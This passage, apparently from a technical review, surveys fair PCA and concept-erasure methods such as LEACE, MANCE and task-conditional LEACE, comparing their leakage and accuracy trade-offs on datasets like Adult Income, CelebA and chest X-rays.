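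Their main advance is in memory use. The algorithm reads the data in small batches and discards each one, so it never stores the whole dataset or a d × d covariance matrix. This let them process full-resolution photographs of celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset. They also prove how the error in both the variance kept and the fairness constraint depends on the number of samples.

### Semidefinite programming

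Fair PCA with both constraints predates the fast algorithm. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Convex Formulations for Fair Principal Component Analysis*, define fairness through decisions instead of covariances. They measure a projection's unfairness by how well a classifier could identify the group from the projected data. For each classifier and threshold, they take the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions, and they want this difference to be small for a whole family of classifiers. It is then equally small for any classifier in the family trained for another purpose, such as predicting loan defaults.

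To turn this into constraints, they bound the gap for linear classifiers. Let m_j and s_j be the mean and variance of a linear score in group j. If the scores are normally distributed, the gap is at most

√(¼(s_1/s_0 + (m_1 − m_0)²/s_0 + log(s_0/s_1) − 1)).

This is zero exactly when the means and variances are equal. For the first coordinate of the running example, the bound is 0.71, while the largest actual gap is about 0.52.

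Olfat and Aswani then replace U with the matrix P = UUᵀ, limit the mean difference that remains after projection, and penalise differences in covariance. Requiring P to have rank k makes the problem hard, so they require only that its trace be at most k. This gives a semidefinite programme, a type of matrix optimisation problem that standard software can solve. They prove that relaxing the rank requirement does not change the optimal value in ordinary PCA, but the proof does not cover the covariance terms.

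If the allowed mean difference is zero and there is no covariance term, the semidefinite programme has the same solution as the two-step algorithm of Kleindessner and colleagues. Olfat and Aswani's experiments therefore also show what each constraint contributes. They reduced 15 datasets to five dimensions, trained support vector machines to predict a protected attribute, and measured the gap on held-out data. The table shows four of the datasets, and each cell gives the result for ordinary PCA, then with equal means, then with both constraints.

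| Dataset | Variance kept (%) | Gap, linear classifier | Gap, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 11.4 / 9.3 / 5.3 | 0.54 / 0.14 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.35 / 0.15 |
| Wine Quality | 50.2 / 37.3 / 10.1 | 0.97 / 0.21 / 0.06 | 0.96 / 0.51 / 0.13 |
| Steel | 46.1 / 40.8 / 11.9 | 0.64 / 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.71 / 0.51 / 0.22 |
| Magic | 61.9 / 29.6 / 25.4 | 0.32 / 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.33 / 0.21 / 0.30 |

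Equal means account for most of the improvement against linear classifiers, and the covariance constraint matters more against nonlinear ones. Adding the constraint reduced the kernel classifier's gap on 12 of the 15 datasets and increased it on the other three, including Magic. The constraint also reduced the variance kept on every dataset, sometimes to less than a third of the amount kept with equal means alone.

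Olfat and Aswani also applied fair PCA to clustering, which doesn't require training a classifier. A health insurer might group customers by daily activity and set prices by group, which could discriminate by age. They used activity records from about 6,000 women, 36 percent of whom were over 40, and sorted the women into three clusters. After ordinary PCA, the share of women over 40 ranged from 9 to 43 percent across the clusters. With the constraint on group means, it ranged from 33 to 39 percent, and with constraints on both means and covariances, from 36 to 37 percent.

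Hiding two attributes separately does not hide their combination. Olfat and Aswani point out that data can be fair with respect to gender and race separately but still allow discrimination against women of one racial group. Preventing this requires further constraints for the combined groups.

### Matching whole distributions

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) object in *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold* that two groups can have the same mean and covariance and still be easy to tell apart. In their three-dimensional example, one group is a single elongated normal cloud, and the other is two small round clouds centred at (1,1,1) and (−1,−1,−1). The groups' means and covariances are equal, so Olfat and Aswani's constraints have no effect, and the two small clouds remain visible after projection. Removing the direction (1,1,1) would make the groups identical.

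They therefore minimise the *maximum mean discrepancy* between the projected groups, which is the largest difference between the group averages of any function in a chosen class. With the Gaussian kernel they use, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It still compares means, but of infinitely many nonlinear features of the projected data.

The problem has no closed-form solution under this constraint, so their algorithm searches directly over matrices U with perpendicular columns of length 1 and increases the penalty for unfairness until the discrepancy is small enough. They prove only that it approaches a local optimum. It also can't produce a perfectly fair projection where none exists, as in the circle example.

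Kleindessner and colleagues compared running times on synthetic data with k = 5. At 100 dimensions, the semidefinite programme took more than 2,000 seconds and distribution matching took about 1.3. At 800 dimensions, distribution matching took about 43 seconds, while fair PCA and its variants each took less than half a second. Distribution matching also slows as k grows, and took about 290 seconds at 100 dimensions with k = 50.

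### Adult Income in ten dimensions

Kleindessner and colleagues also compared the methods on Adult Income, a census dataset with 97 features. Each method reduced the data to 10 dimensions while hiding gender, and classifiers then predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap is the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn above that amount. The settings for distribution matching are the discrepancies it tolerates.

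| Method | Variance kept (%) | Linear: accuracy (%) | Linear: gap | Kernel: accuracy (%) | Kernel: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 21.8 | 82.7 | 0.18 | 93.6 | 0.16 |
| Fair PCA | 19.6 | 81.3 | 0.04 | 93.4 | 0.16 |
| Covariance variant, l = 0.85d | 15.8 | 75.1 | 0.00 | 91.8 | 0.15 |
| Covariance variant, l = 0.5d | 12.8 | 75.1 | 0.00 | 86.9 | 0.09 |
| Fair kernel PCA | – | 78.3 | 0.02 | 79.9 | 0.04 |
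| Semidefinite programme | 15.5 | 77.7 | 0.03 | 91.7 | 0.13 |
| Distribution matching, 10⁻³ | 18.9 | 80.5 | 0.03 | 93.1 | 0.15 |
| Distribution matching, 10⁻⁶ | 12.4 | 75.1 | 0.00 | 83.6 | 0.05 |

Fair PCA works well for the linear classifier, reducing the gap from 0.18 to 0.04 and accuracy by only 1.4 points. For the kernel classifier, the gap stays at 0.16. The covariance variant with l = 0.5d reduces this gap to 0.09, but accuracy falls from 93.4 to 86.9 percent.

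The linear classifier's gaps of zero are not very impressive. About 75.1 percent of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so a classifier that predicts this for everyone is 75.1 percent accurate and has no gap. These projections apparently left the linear classifier with nothing useful to predict from.

Fair kernel PCA, which applies the same two steps to nonlinear features, has the smallest gap for the kernel classifier, but also the lowest accuracy. It needs on the order of n³ operations for n data points, so Kleindessner and colleagues could not run it on their largest samples.

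An unchanged gap does not prove that the kernel classifier recovered gender. More of the men than of the women earn over $50,000, and an accurate classifier has to reproduce most of that difference. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) gives the exact limit. Let π_0 and π_1 be the true shares of positive outcomes in the two groups, and e_0 and e_1 the classifier's error rates. If both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, then

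e_0 + e_1 ≥ |π_0 − π_1|.

To see why, suppose the common rate is a. The error rate is then at least |π_0 − a| in group 0 and at least |π_1 − a| in group 1, so the two error rates add up to at least |π_0 − π_1|.

The results for German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, show this limit. In 10 dimensions, the kernel classifier was 99.9 percent accurate after both ordinary and fair PCA, and the gap between age groups was 0.12 each time. A classifier this accurate reproduces the difference between the groups in the data. Removing the gap would require error rates in the two groups that add up to about 12 percentage points. The accuracy is implausibly high for new applicants, so the researchers probably tested the classifier on its training data. The kernel accuracies on Adult Income may be too high for the same reason.

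Kleindessner and colleagues also applied fair PCA to the raw pixels of the CelebA faces. Erasing the concept of glasses added something resembling glasses to every face, making it hard to tell who had worn them. Erasing moustaches and beards gave similar results. The method failed for hats and baldness, because every edited face still looked hatless or not bald. The researchers suspect that hats and hair vary too much from picture to picture.

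### Fair PCA in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work called fair PCA pursues a different goal, which Samadi and colleagues introduced in 2018. They wanted the compression to be about equally accurate for every group, and did not try to hide group membership. In the running example, both classes have the same average squared deviation from the overall mean in every direction, so every projection, including ordinary PCA, is already fair in this sense, even though it may leave the class means far apart. When Kleindessner and colleagues tested Samadi and colleagues' method on Adult Income, the gap was 0.13 for the linear classifier and 0.18 for the kernel classifier, about the same as with ordinary PCA.

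Research has made this second goal much faster to compute. According to *Achieving Fair PCA Using Joint Eigenvalue Decomposition* (2025), the original semidefinite programme takes time proportional to d to the power 6.5, so doubling the number of dimensions, d, makes it about 90 times slower. Shen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization*, found a method that runs eight times faster and takes at most 85 percent longer than ordinary PCA. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) computes each direction as the leading eigenvector of a weighted average of the groups' covariance matrices. Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, similarly prove that, under a condition on the eigenvalues, minimising the worst group's excess error over all k directions together is the same as ordinary PCA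 with different weights for the groups. None of these methods requires equal group means.

Other papers apply the equal-means constraint to new methods. *Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to canonical correlation analysis, which looks for related directions in two kinds of data, such as two types of brain scan. The method restricts each dataset to the directions perpendicular to its own difference in group means, then looks for correlations in what remains. *Incorporating Fairness Constraints into Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer and Epifanio, 2025) describes each data point as a mixture of a few extreme examples and adds a penalty when the average mixtures differ between groups, which makes the group means more similar without forcing them to be equal. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence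 Analysis* (2025) uses plain projections but tries to keep directions that help predict the task label, much as SPLINCE does.

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) applies the null-space step to nonlinear features. The method computes the cosines of many random weighted sums of a representation's coordinates, then projects out the directions in which the groups' average cosines differ. An optional second stage also removes directions in which the covariances of these features differ between groups. The method can run inside a network during training, with the group averages updated after each batch, so later layers are trained on the edited features.

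Mogharabin and colleagues argue that this removes group information from the representation, rather than just stopping one kind of classifier from detecting it. But they prove independence for every function only under an affine model of how the group affects the features. Without that assumption, equal means guarantee only linear guardedness for the edited features.

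## Where equal means stop protecting a concept

Equal class means protect a concept from a reader that is linear, uses only the edited vector and minimises a convex loss. The threshold example showed how this protection can fail when the loss is not convex. In practice, the reader may also be a neural network, a chain of classifiers, or a person who already knows something else about the input. Even an edit that hides the concept from all of them can produce vectors on which the rest of the network performs badly.

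### Nonlinear readers

Suppose class 0 lies evenly around a circle of radius 1, and class 1 around a circle of radius 3 with the same centre. Both class means are at the centre, so the mean difference is zero. LEACE changes nothing, and steering adds the zero vector. A linear threshold classifies at most about 70 percent of points correctly. But x₁² + x₂² is 1 for every point in class 0 and 9 for every point in class 1, so a classifier that computes it can label every point correctly.

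This breaks erasure whenever someone trains a nonlinear model on the edited vectors. It can also break steering, because the network's later layers are nonlinear and may still treat the two rings differently.

Real representations have the same weakness. He and colleagues used LEACE to hide facial attributes in vectors that four image models computed for CelebA photographs, then trained attackers on the edited vectors. On photographs of new people, the average area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.538 to 0.554 for linear attackers and 0.863 to 0.903 for small neural networks, depending on the image model.

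Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, found similar leakage in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased sycophancy, gender or safety from vectors in the middle layer of each model. After LEACE, a small neural probe still beat the majority guess by about 18 percentage points on average. The leakage depended heavily on the concept. They also followed LEACE with a projection that removes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. The probe's accuracy was then 0.3 points above the majority guess for sycophancy (56.3 versus 56.0 percent), but still 14.8 points above it for gender.

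### How much perfect erasure can keep

A nonlinear edit can fix the ring example by moving every point to radius 2 without changing its direction from the centre. The two classes then have the same distribution, so no reader can tell them apart, and the edit keeps all the information about direction. Its mean squared displacement is 1. A shared affine map could make the distributions equal only by sending every point to the same place, because the outer ring varies more in every direction.

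The example also refutes a theorem that would rule out nonlinear erasure almost entirely. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states that, among all maps whose output is independent of the concept, sending every input to the overall mean changes the representations least. For the rings, that map produces a mean squared change of 5, compared with 1 for the move to radius 2.

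*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a sounder limit. Let X′ be the edited representation, computed from X alone. The information that X′ carries about X then splits into two parts:

I(X′; X) = I(X′; Z) + I(X′; X | Z).

Perfect erasure makes the first part zero, and the second part can't exceed H(X | Z), the uncertainty about X that remains once we know its class. A perfect eraser can therefore keep at most H(X | Z) bits of information about X.

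Suppose that class 0 contains the values x₁ and x₂, class 1 contains x₃ and x₄, and all four are equally common. Replacing x₁ and x₃ with A, and x₂ and x₄ with B, hides the class and keeps 1 of the original 2 bits, which is the maximum. This works because the two classes have the same list of probabilities. According to the paper, no eraser can reach the limit when the lists differ. That is true of fixed replacements, but not of random ones, which the paper also allows. In this example, the classes are equally common but have different lists:

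| Class | Original value | Share of its class | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ | 1/2 | A |
| 0 | x₂ | 1/2 | B or C, equally often |
| 1 | x₃ | 3/4 | A with probability 2/3, otherwise B |
| 1 | x₄ | 1/4 | C |

Both classes now produce A half the time and B and C each a quarter of the time, so the new value does not reveal the class. Someone who knows the class can still work out the original value from the new one, so the edit keeps all of H(X | Z), about 0.91 bits.

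The limit assumes that X takes finitely many values and that the classes share none of them. Neural representations are continuous, so the paper has to estimate their distributions from samples, which is difficult for the 3,072-dimensional text embeddings in one of its experiments. The limit also concerns only information. A network that takes x₁ as input may be unable to use A, even if A carries the same information.

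### Nonlinear erasers in practice

Researchers have tried several ways to learn a nonlinear eraser from data. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains a projection to give the classes similar distributions. This brings the accuracy of nonlinear probes close to chance, but the protection weakens as the projection keeps more dimensions.

In Obliviator, Akbari and colleagues train an encoder to reduce the dependence between the representation and the concept, using smooth functions to detect that dependence. They warn that too much training before erasure can make the representation too irregular for those functions to constrain.

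The encoder that Simai and colleagues use for steering is also a nonlinear eraser. They prove that if the encoder's output were fully independent of the concept and the decoder's reconstruction were perfect, the output would keep exactly H(X | Z) bits. On Bios with BERT, they report a better trade-off between hiding gender and predicting occupation than Obliviator. In a simulation, small departures from their assumption that the concept is independent of everything else made erasure and steering only slightly worse.

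MANCE, short for manifold-aware concept erasure, edits the vectors in small steps. The method goes through 60 rounds of the following procedure:

1. Train a neural probe to predict the concept from the current vectors. To save time, a new probe replaces the old one only every eight rounds.
2. For each vector x, find its nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and compute the few directions in which those neighbours vary most.
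3. Take the direction in which the probe's score changes fastest, and keep only the part that lies within the neighbours' directions. Give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more, and scale the result to length 1. Call it u.
4. Replace x with x − λ(uᵀx)u. The number λ is as large as possible, up to 64, without moving x by more than a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

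With λ = 1, the last step would delete the component of x along u. In the language experiments, λ averaged about 29, which means many steps must move the component far past zero, reversing its sign. These steps are closer to short pushes than to projections.

Avitan and colleagues also tested two extended versions. MANCE+ applies LEACE before the first round, and MANCE++ applies both LEACE and the covariance projection. To measure damage, they chose a control task for each concept, such as predicting occupation after erasing gender. For each method, they picked the round with the least leakage among those that lowered control-task accuracy by no more than a set limit. There were 39 settings, three concepts for each of 13 models. The table shows average leakage in percentage points above the majority guess, and the number of settings in which the probe fell to chance, out of those in which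 the method stayed within the limit.

| Method | Leakage, limit of 1 point | At chance | Leakage, limit of 5 points | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| LEACE and covariance projection | 9.6 | 12 of 30 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 1.8 | 24 of 39 |
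| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23 of 38 | 0.7 | 29 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

MANCE++ also did well on CelebA when the control tasks were the five attributes most correlated with the erased one. It kept the loss within one point for 19 of 40 attributes and reached chance on 15 of them. Obliviator stayed within one point for only two.

The reported leakage of zero probably understates the true leakage somewhat. Avitan and colleagues chose the best round using the same test data on which they report leakage, an advantage that one-step methods like LEACE don't have. Their test probe was also weaker than the probes that guided the edits, with 128 hidden units and 200 training steps instead of 512 and 800, so a stronger probe might recover more. The comparison with Obliviator is uncertain too, because in another table in the paper, Obliviator stays within the one-point limit in only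 13 settings instead of 39. Still, the fall from 18 points to nearly zero is too large for these problems to explain easily.

The improvement requires more computation. MANCE took about eight minutes on a fast graphics processor for one model and concept, compared with four seconds for LEACE. MANCE also has to search the stored unedited vectors whenever it edits a new input.

### The conjecture that no general defence exists

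Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that preventing every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept while preserving other information is computationally intractable, unless we know in detail how the data arose. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the ring example, an eraser has to compute each point's distance from the centre, which already identifies the class.

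Their worst case is a representation that contains the label in encrypted form. Someone with the key could read the label, but an eraser without the key could not feasibly find what to remove, so it could protect the label only by deleting much more.

The worst case may be rare in practice, since later layers must be able to use the information a network stores. However, Belrose and colleagues also cite earlier work in which erasers built around one kind of nonlinear function protected poorly against other kinds. MANCE's results are compatible with the conjecture because they concern one type of probe. The theorems of Simai and colleagues are also compatible with it, because they describe an ideal eraser without showing that anyone can find it efficiently.

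### Stacked classifiers

A concept can also leak through a system whose parts are all linear classifiers. Suppose the data form four equally common clusters, with class A at (1,1) and (−1,−1) and class B at (−1,1) and (1,−1). Both class means are (0,0).

A classifier with four outputs can use the four cluster centres as its weights. The point (1,1) gets the scores 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier chooses the first output. It identifies the other clusters in the same way. A second linear classifier that takes only this choice as input can then separate A from B without error.

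The four scores are linear, so their averages are the same in both classes. The leak comes from choosing the largest score, which is nonlinear. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the same construction works whenever straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one class. They point out that they and earlier researchers had overlooked this when they assumed that a linear output layer could not recover an erased concept.

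They then tested the construction on their gender-erased BERT representations of the Bios biographies. They trained a classifier with several outputs together with a second that predicted gender from the first one's choice. With four to eight outputs, the pair recovered gender perfectly.

The first classifier in that experiment was trained only to help the second, so the perfect recovery shows what a deliberate attacker could do. An ordinary classifier may leak far less, as Ravfogel and colleagues found when they trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of occupations.

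Belrose and colleagues observe that a stack of two classifiers is nonlinear. Such a stack is in effect a small neural network, and it can arise without anyone setting out to build a nonlinear attacker. For example, a language model's final layer scores every token and often picks the highest-scoring one, and another program may then use that choice.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a two-output classifier's decision leaks no more than a thresholded linear predictor could extract, because relabelling the two outcomes of a threshold gives another thresholded predictor. But equal means do not limit what thresholded predictors can extract, as the example with 90 percent accuracy showed, so a two-output classifier's decision can still leak the concept.

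A better defence is to check the decisions themselves. If each decision is a vector with a 1 for the chosen output and 0 elsewhere, the mean vector for a class gives the frequency of each output in that class. In the example, the means are (½, 0, ½, 0) for class A and (0, ½, 0, ½) for class B. If they were equal, the decision would be independent of the class, so knowing the decision would not help predict the class. Equal means are therefore enough for complete erasure when each vector represents a single decision.

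Steering has the same weakness. Even if a steered model's average scores match those for the target class, the tokens it generates can still depend on the original class.

### Leakage within task groups

Suppose a hospital represents each patient by one number, which is 1 for women with a disease and men without it, and 0 for everyone else. If half the women and half the men have the disease, the average is ½ for both sexes. The gap between women and men is +1 among patients with the disease and −1 among the others, so the gaps cancel in the overall average. But anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can still work out the patient's sex from the number.

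A nonlinear eraser would have nothing to remove here, because the number by itself is completely independent of sex. He et al. use an equivalent example to show that even perfect erasure over the whole dataset can leave *conditional leakage*, which is information about the concept among inputs with the same task label.

As with gender and occupation in the Bios biographies, the problem is unavoidable when the task and the concept are correlated. Suppose that within each task group, both concept classes have the same mean, m₊ for positive cases and m₋ for negative ones. If π₁ and π₀ are the shares of positive cases in the two concept classes, the overall class means differ by

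(π₁ − π₀)(m₊ − m₋).

When a concept's class means are equal within each task group, they are equal overall only if the concept classes have equal shares of positive cases or the positive and negative cases have the same mean. If the shares differ, an edit that equalises the class means both overall and within each task group must therefore remove the average difference between positive and negative cases that a linear task classifier relies on.

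He and colleagues tested the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. In their scenario, the hospital shares image vectors so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which would reveal earlier treatment. About 88 percent of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11 percent of those without.

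They fitted the erasers to one set of patients, trained attackers on a second and tested them on a third. Some attackers received only the edited vector, and others also received the diagnosis. For attackers given the diagnosis, He and colleagues compared patients only with others who had the same diagnosis. The table gives areas under the ROC curve for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

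| Prediction | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, attackers can still distinguish patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis, even though LEACE passes two common audits here. A linear probe retrained on the fitting data scores exactly 0.5, and the attack that doesn't use the diagnosis scores 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

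LEACE also makes pneumothorax much harder for a linear classifier to detect. Suppose a pneumothorax raises the classifier's average score by d, whether or not the patient has a tube. To give patients with and without a tube the same average score, LEACE has to lower the scores of all patients with a tube by 0.77d relative to the others. A patient with both a tube and a pneumothorax then scores on average only 0.23d higher than a patient with neither. This is a serious failure for a diagnostic tool, because it makes a pneumothorax harder to identify in patients who have been treated than in those who haven't.

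*Task-conditional LEACE* instead requires

Cov(PX + b, Z | W = w) = 0

for each value w of the task label W. It is the cheapest affine edit that equalises the concept's class means within every task group. With two task groups and two concept classes, it deletes at most two directions. Fitting requires both labels, but the hospital can then apply the same map to every image without knowing either.

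This edit recovers about three quarters of the performance the linear classifier lost under LEACE, without increasing the leakage within diagnoses, though neither edit stops neural attackers. By design, it keeps the information about tubes that follows from the diagnosis, so an audit that ignored the diagnosis would wrongly rate it as leakier than LEACE.

The linear attacker's scores in the table partly reflect errors in estimating the means, since only about 100 of the images used to fit the erasers show a tube but no pneumothorax. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers to the same images they released, a linear attacker still scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483, close to chance, after the task-conditional version.

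They also tried a published form of oracle erasure, which uses each patient's true label to subtract the part of the vector that the label predicts. Across three image models, it raised the neural attacker's score within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the unedited vectors. This is strong evidence that label-dependent edits can backfire on real data.

On CelebA, where most of the 85 pairs of attributes were only weakly correlated, the task-conditional version mattered much less. It cut the targeted part of the linear classifier's loss by about two thirds in the most strongly correlated third of the pairs, but over all pairs the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method is therefore most useful when the task and the concept are closely linked. Its protection applies only within labelled groups.

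Steering can fail in the same way. In the hospital example, the mean difference is zero, so steering does nothing, although the two diagnosis groups need shifts in opposite directions. If the gaps were +3 and −1, the mean difference would be +1, and steering would move the second group the wrong way.

Correlation causes another problem for steering. Even if a chest tube left no trace of its own in the X-ray vectors, the difference between the class means would be 0.77 times the difference between patients with and without a pneumothorax. Steering from "tube" to "no tube" would then make the patient look healthier. Measuring the mean difference within each diagnosis, or between paired inputs that differ only in the concept, would avoid this.

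### Vectors that the network never produces

The least-squares criterion limits how far an edit moves the vectors, but not where they end up. Suppose a network's natural vectors all lie on a circle of radius 1. Half of class 0 is at (0,1) and half at (0,−1), while all of class 1 is at (1,0). The mean difference is (1,0), so steering moves class 0 to (1,1) and (1,−1), about 1.41 from the centre. If the classes are equally common, LEACE moves class 0 to (½,1) and (½,−1), and class 1 to (½,0). Both edits make the class means equal, but every vector they move ends up off the circle.

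Moving class 0 along the circle to (1,0) would also match the means, but the squared straight-line distance would be 2 instead of 1, so the smallest edit is not always the most natural one.

This does not weaken the guarantee of erasure, and it may not affect a classifier retrained on the edited vectors. It can confound experiments that erase a concept inside a frozen model, because the unfamiliar vectors, rather than the missing concept, may cause some of the change in behaviour. Steering is more vulnerable to this problem because it depends entirely on how a frozen model responds.

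Avitan and colleagues assume that natural representations lie close to a *manifold*, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Their *manifold constraint hypothesis* is that an edit that stays on the manifold damages other concepts less than one that leaves it, if both have the same effect on the target concept. MANCE therefore restricts each step to the directions in which nearby natural representations vary, which approximate the manifold locally.

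AmbCE++, a version of MANCE++ that follows the probe's gradient in any direction, was built to test the hypothesis. With a limit of one point on the control task, AmbCE++ stayed within the limit in only 20 of the 39 language settings and left 5.7 points of leakage, while MANCE++ stayed within it in 33 and left 1.6 points. With a limit of five points, AmbCE++ left 10.0 points of leakage and MANCE++ left none.

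Avitan and colleagues attribute the difference to the manifold constraint, but AmbCE++ also lacks the cap on the length of each step. They tried to compensate by giving it the average λ from MANCE++. But the distance a vector moves is λ times its component along the chosen direction, so the same λ can produce steps of different lengths. For a component of length 1, AmbCE++ moves the vector by about 29, no matter how close its neighbours are. Some of its damage may therefore come from steps that are too long.

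It is also unclear how closely MANCE++ follows the manifold. It begins with LEACE and the covariance projection, neither of which is designed to keep vectors on the manifold, yet it leaks less than plain MANCE. The later steps follow flat approximations to the curved manifold, so they can drift away from it. On a circle, for example, every step along the tangent moves a point slightly outwards. Sixty steps of up to a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours can also carry a vector well beyond its original neighbourhood.

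The control tasks used retrained probes, which measure whether information about other concepts remains, not whether a frozen network can still use it. Avitan and colleagues expect the hypothesis to hold for steering too, but they tested only erasure. A more direct test would put edited vectors back into a running model and compare edits of equal length on and off the manifold.
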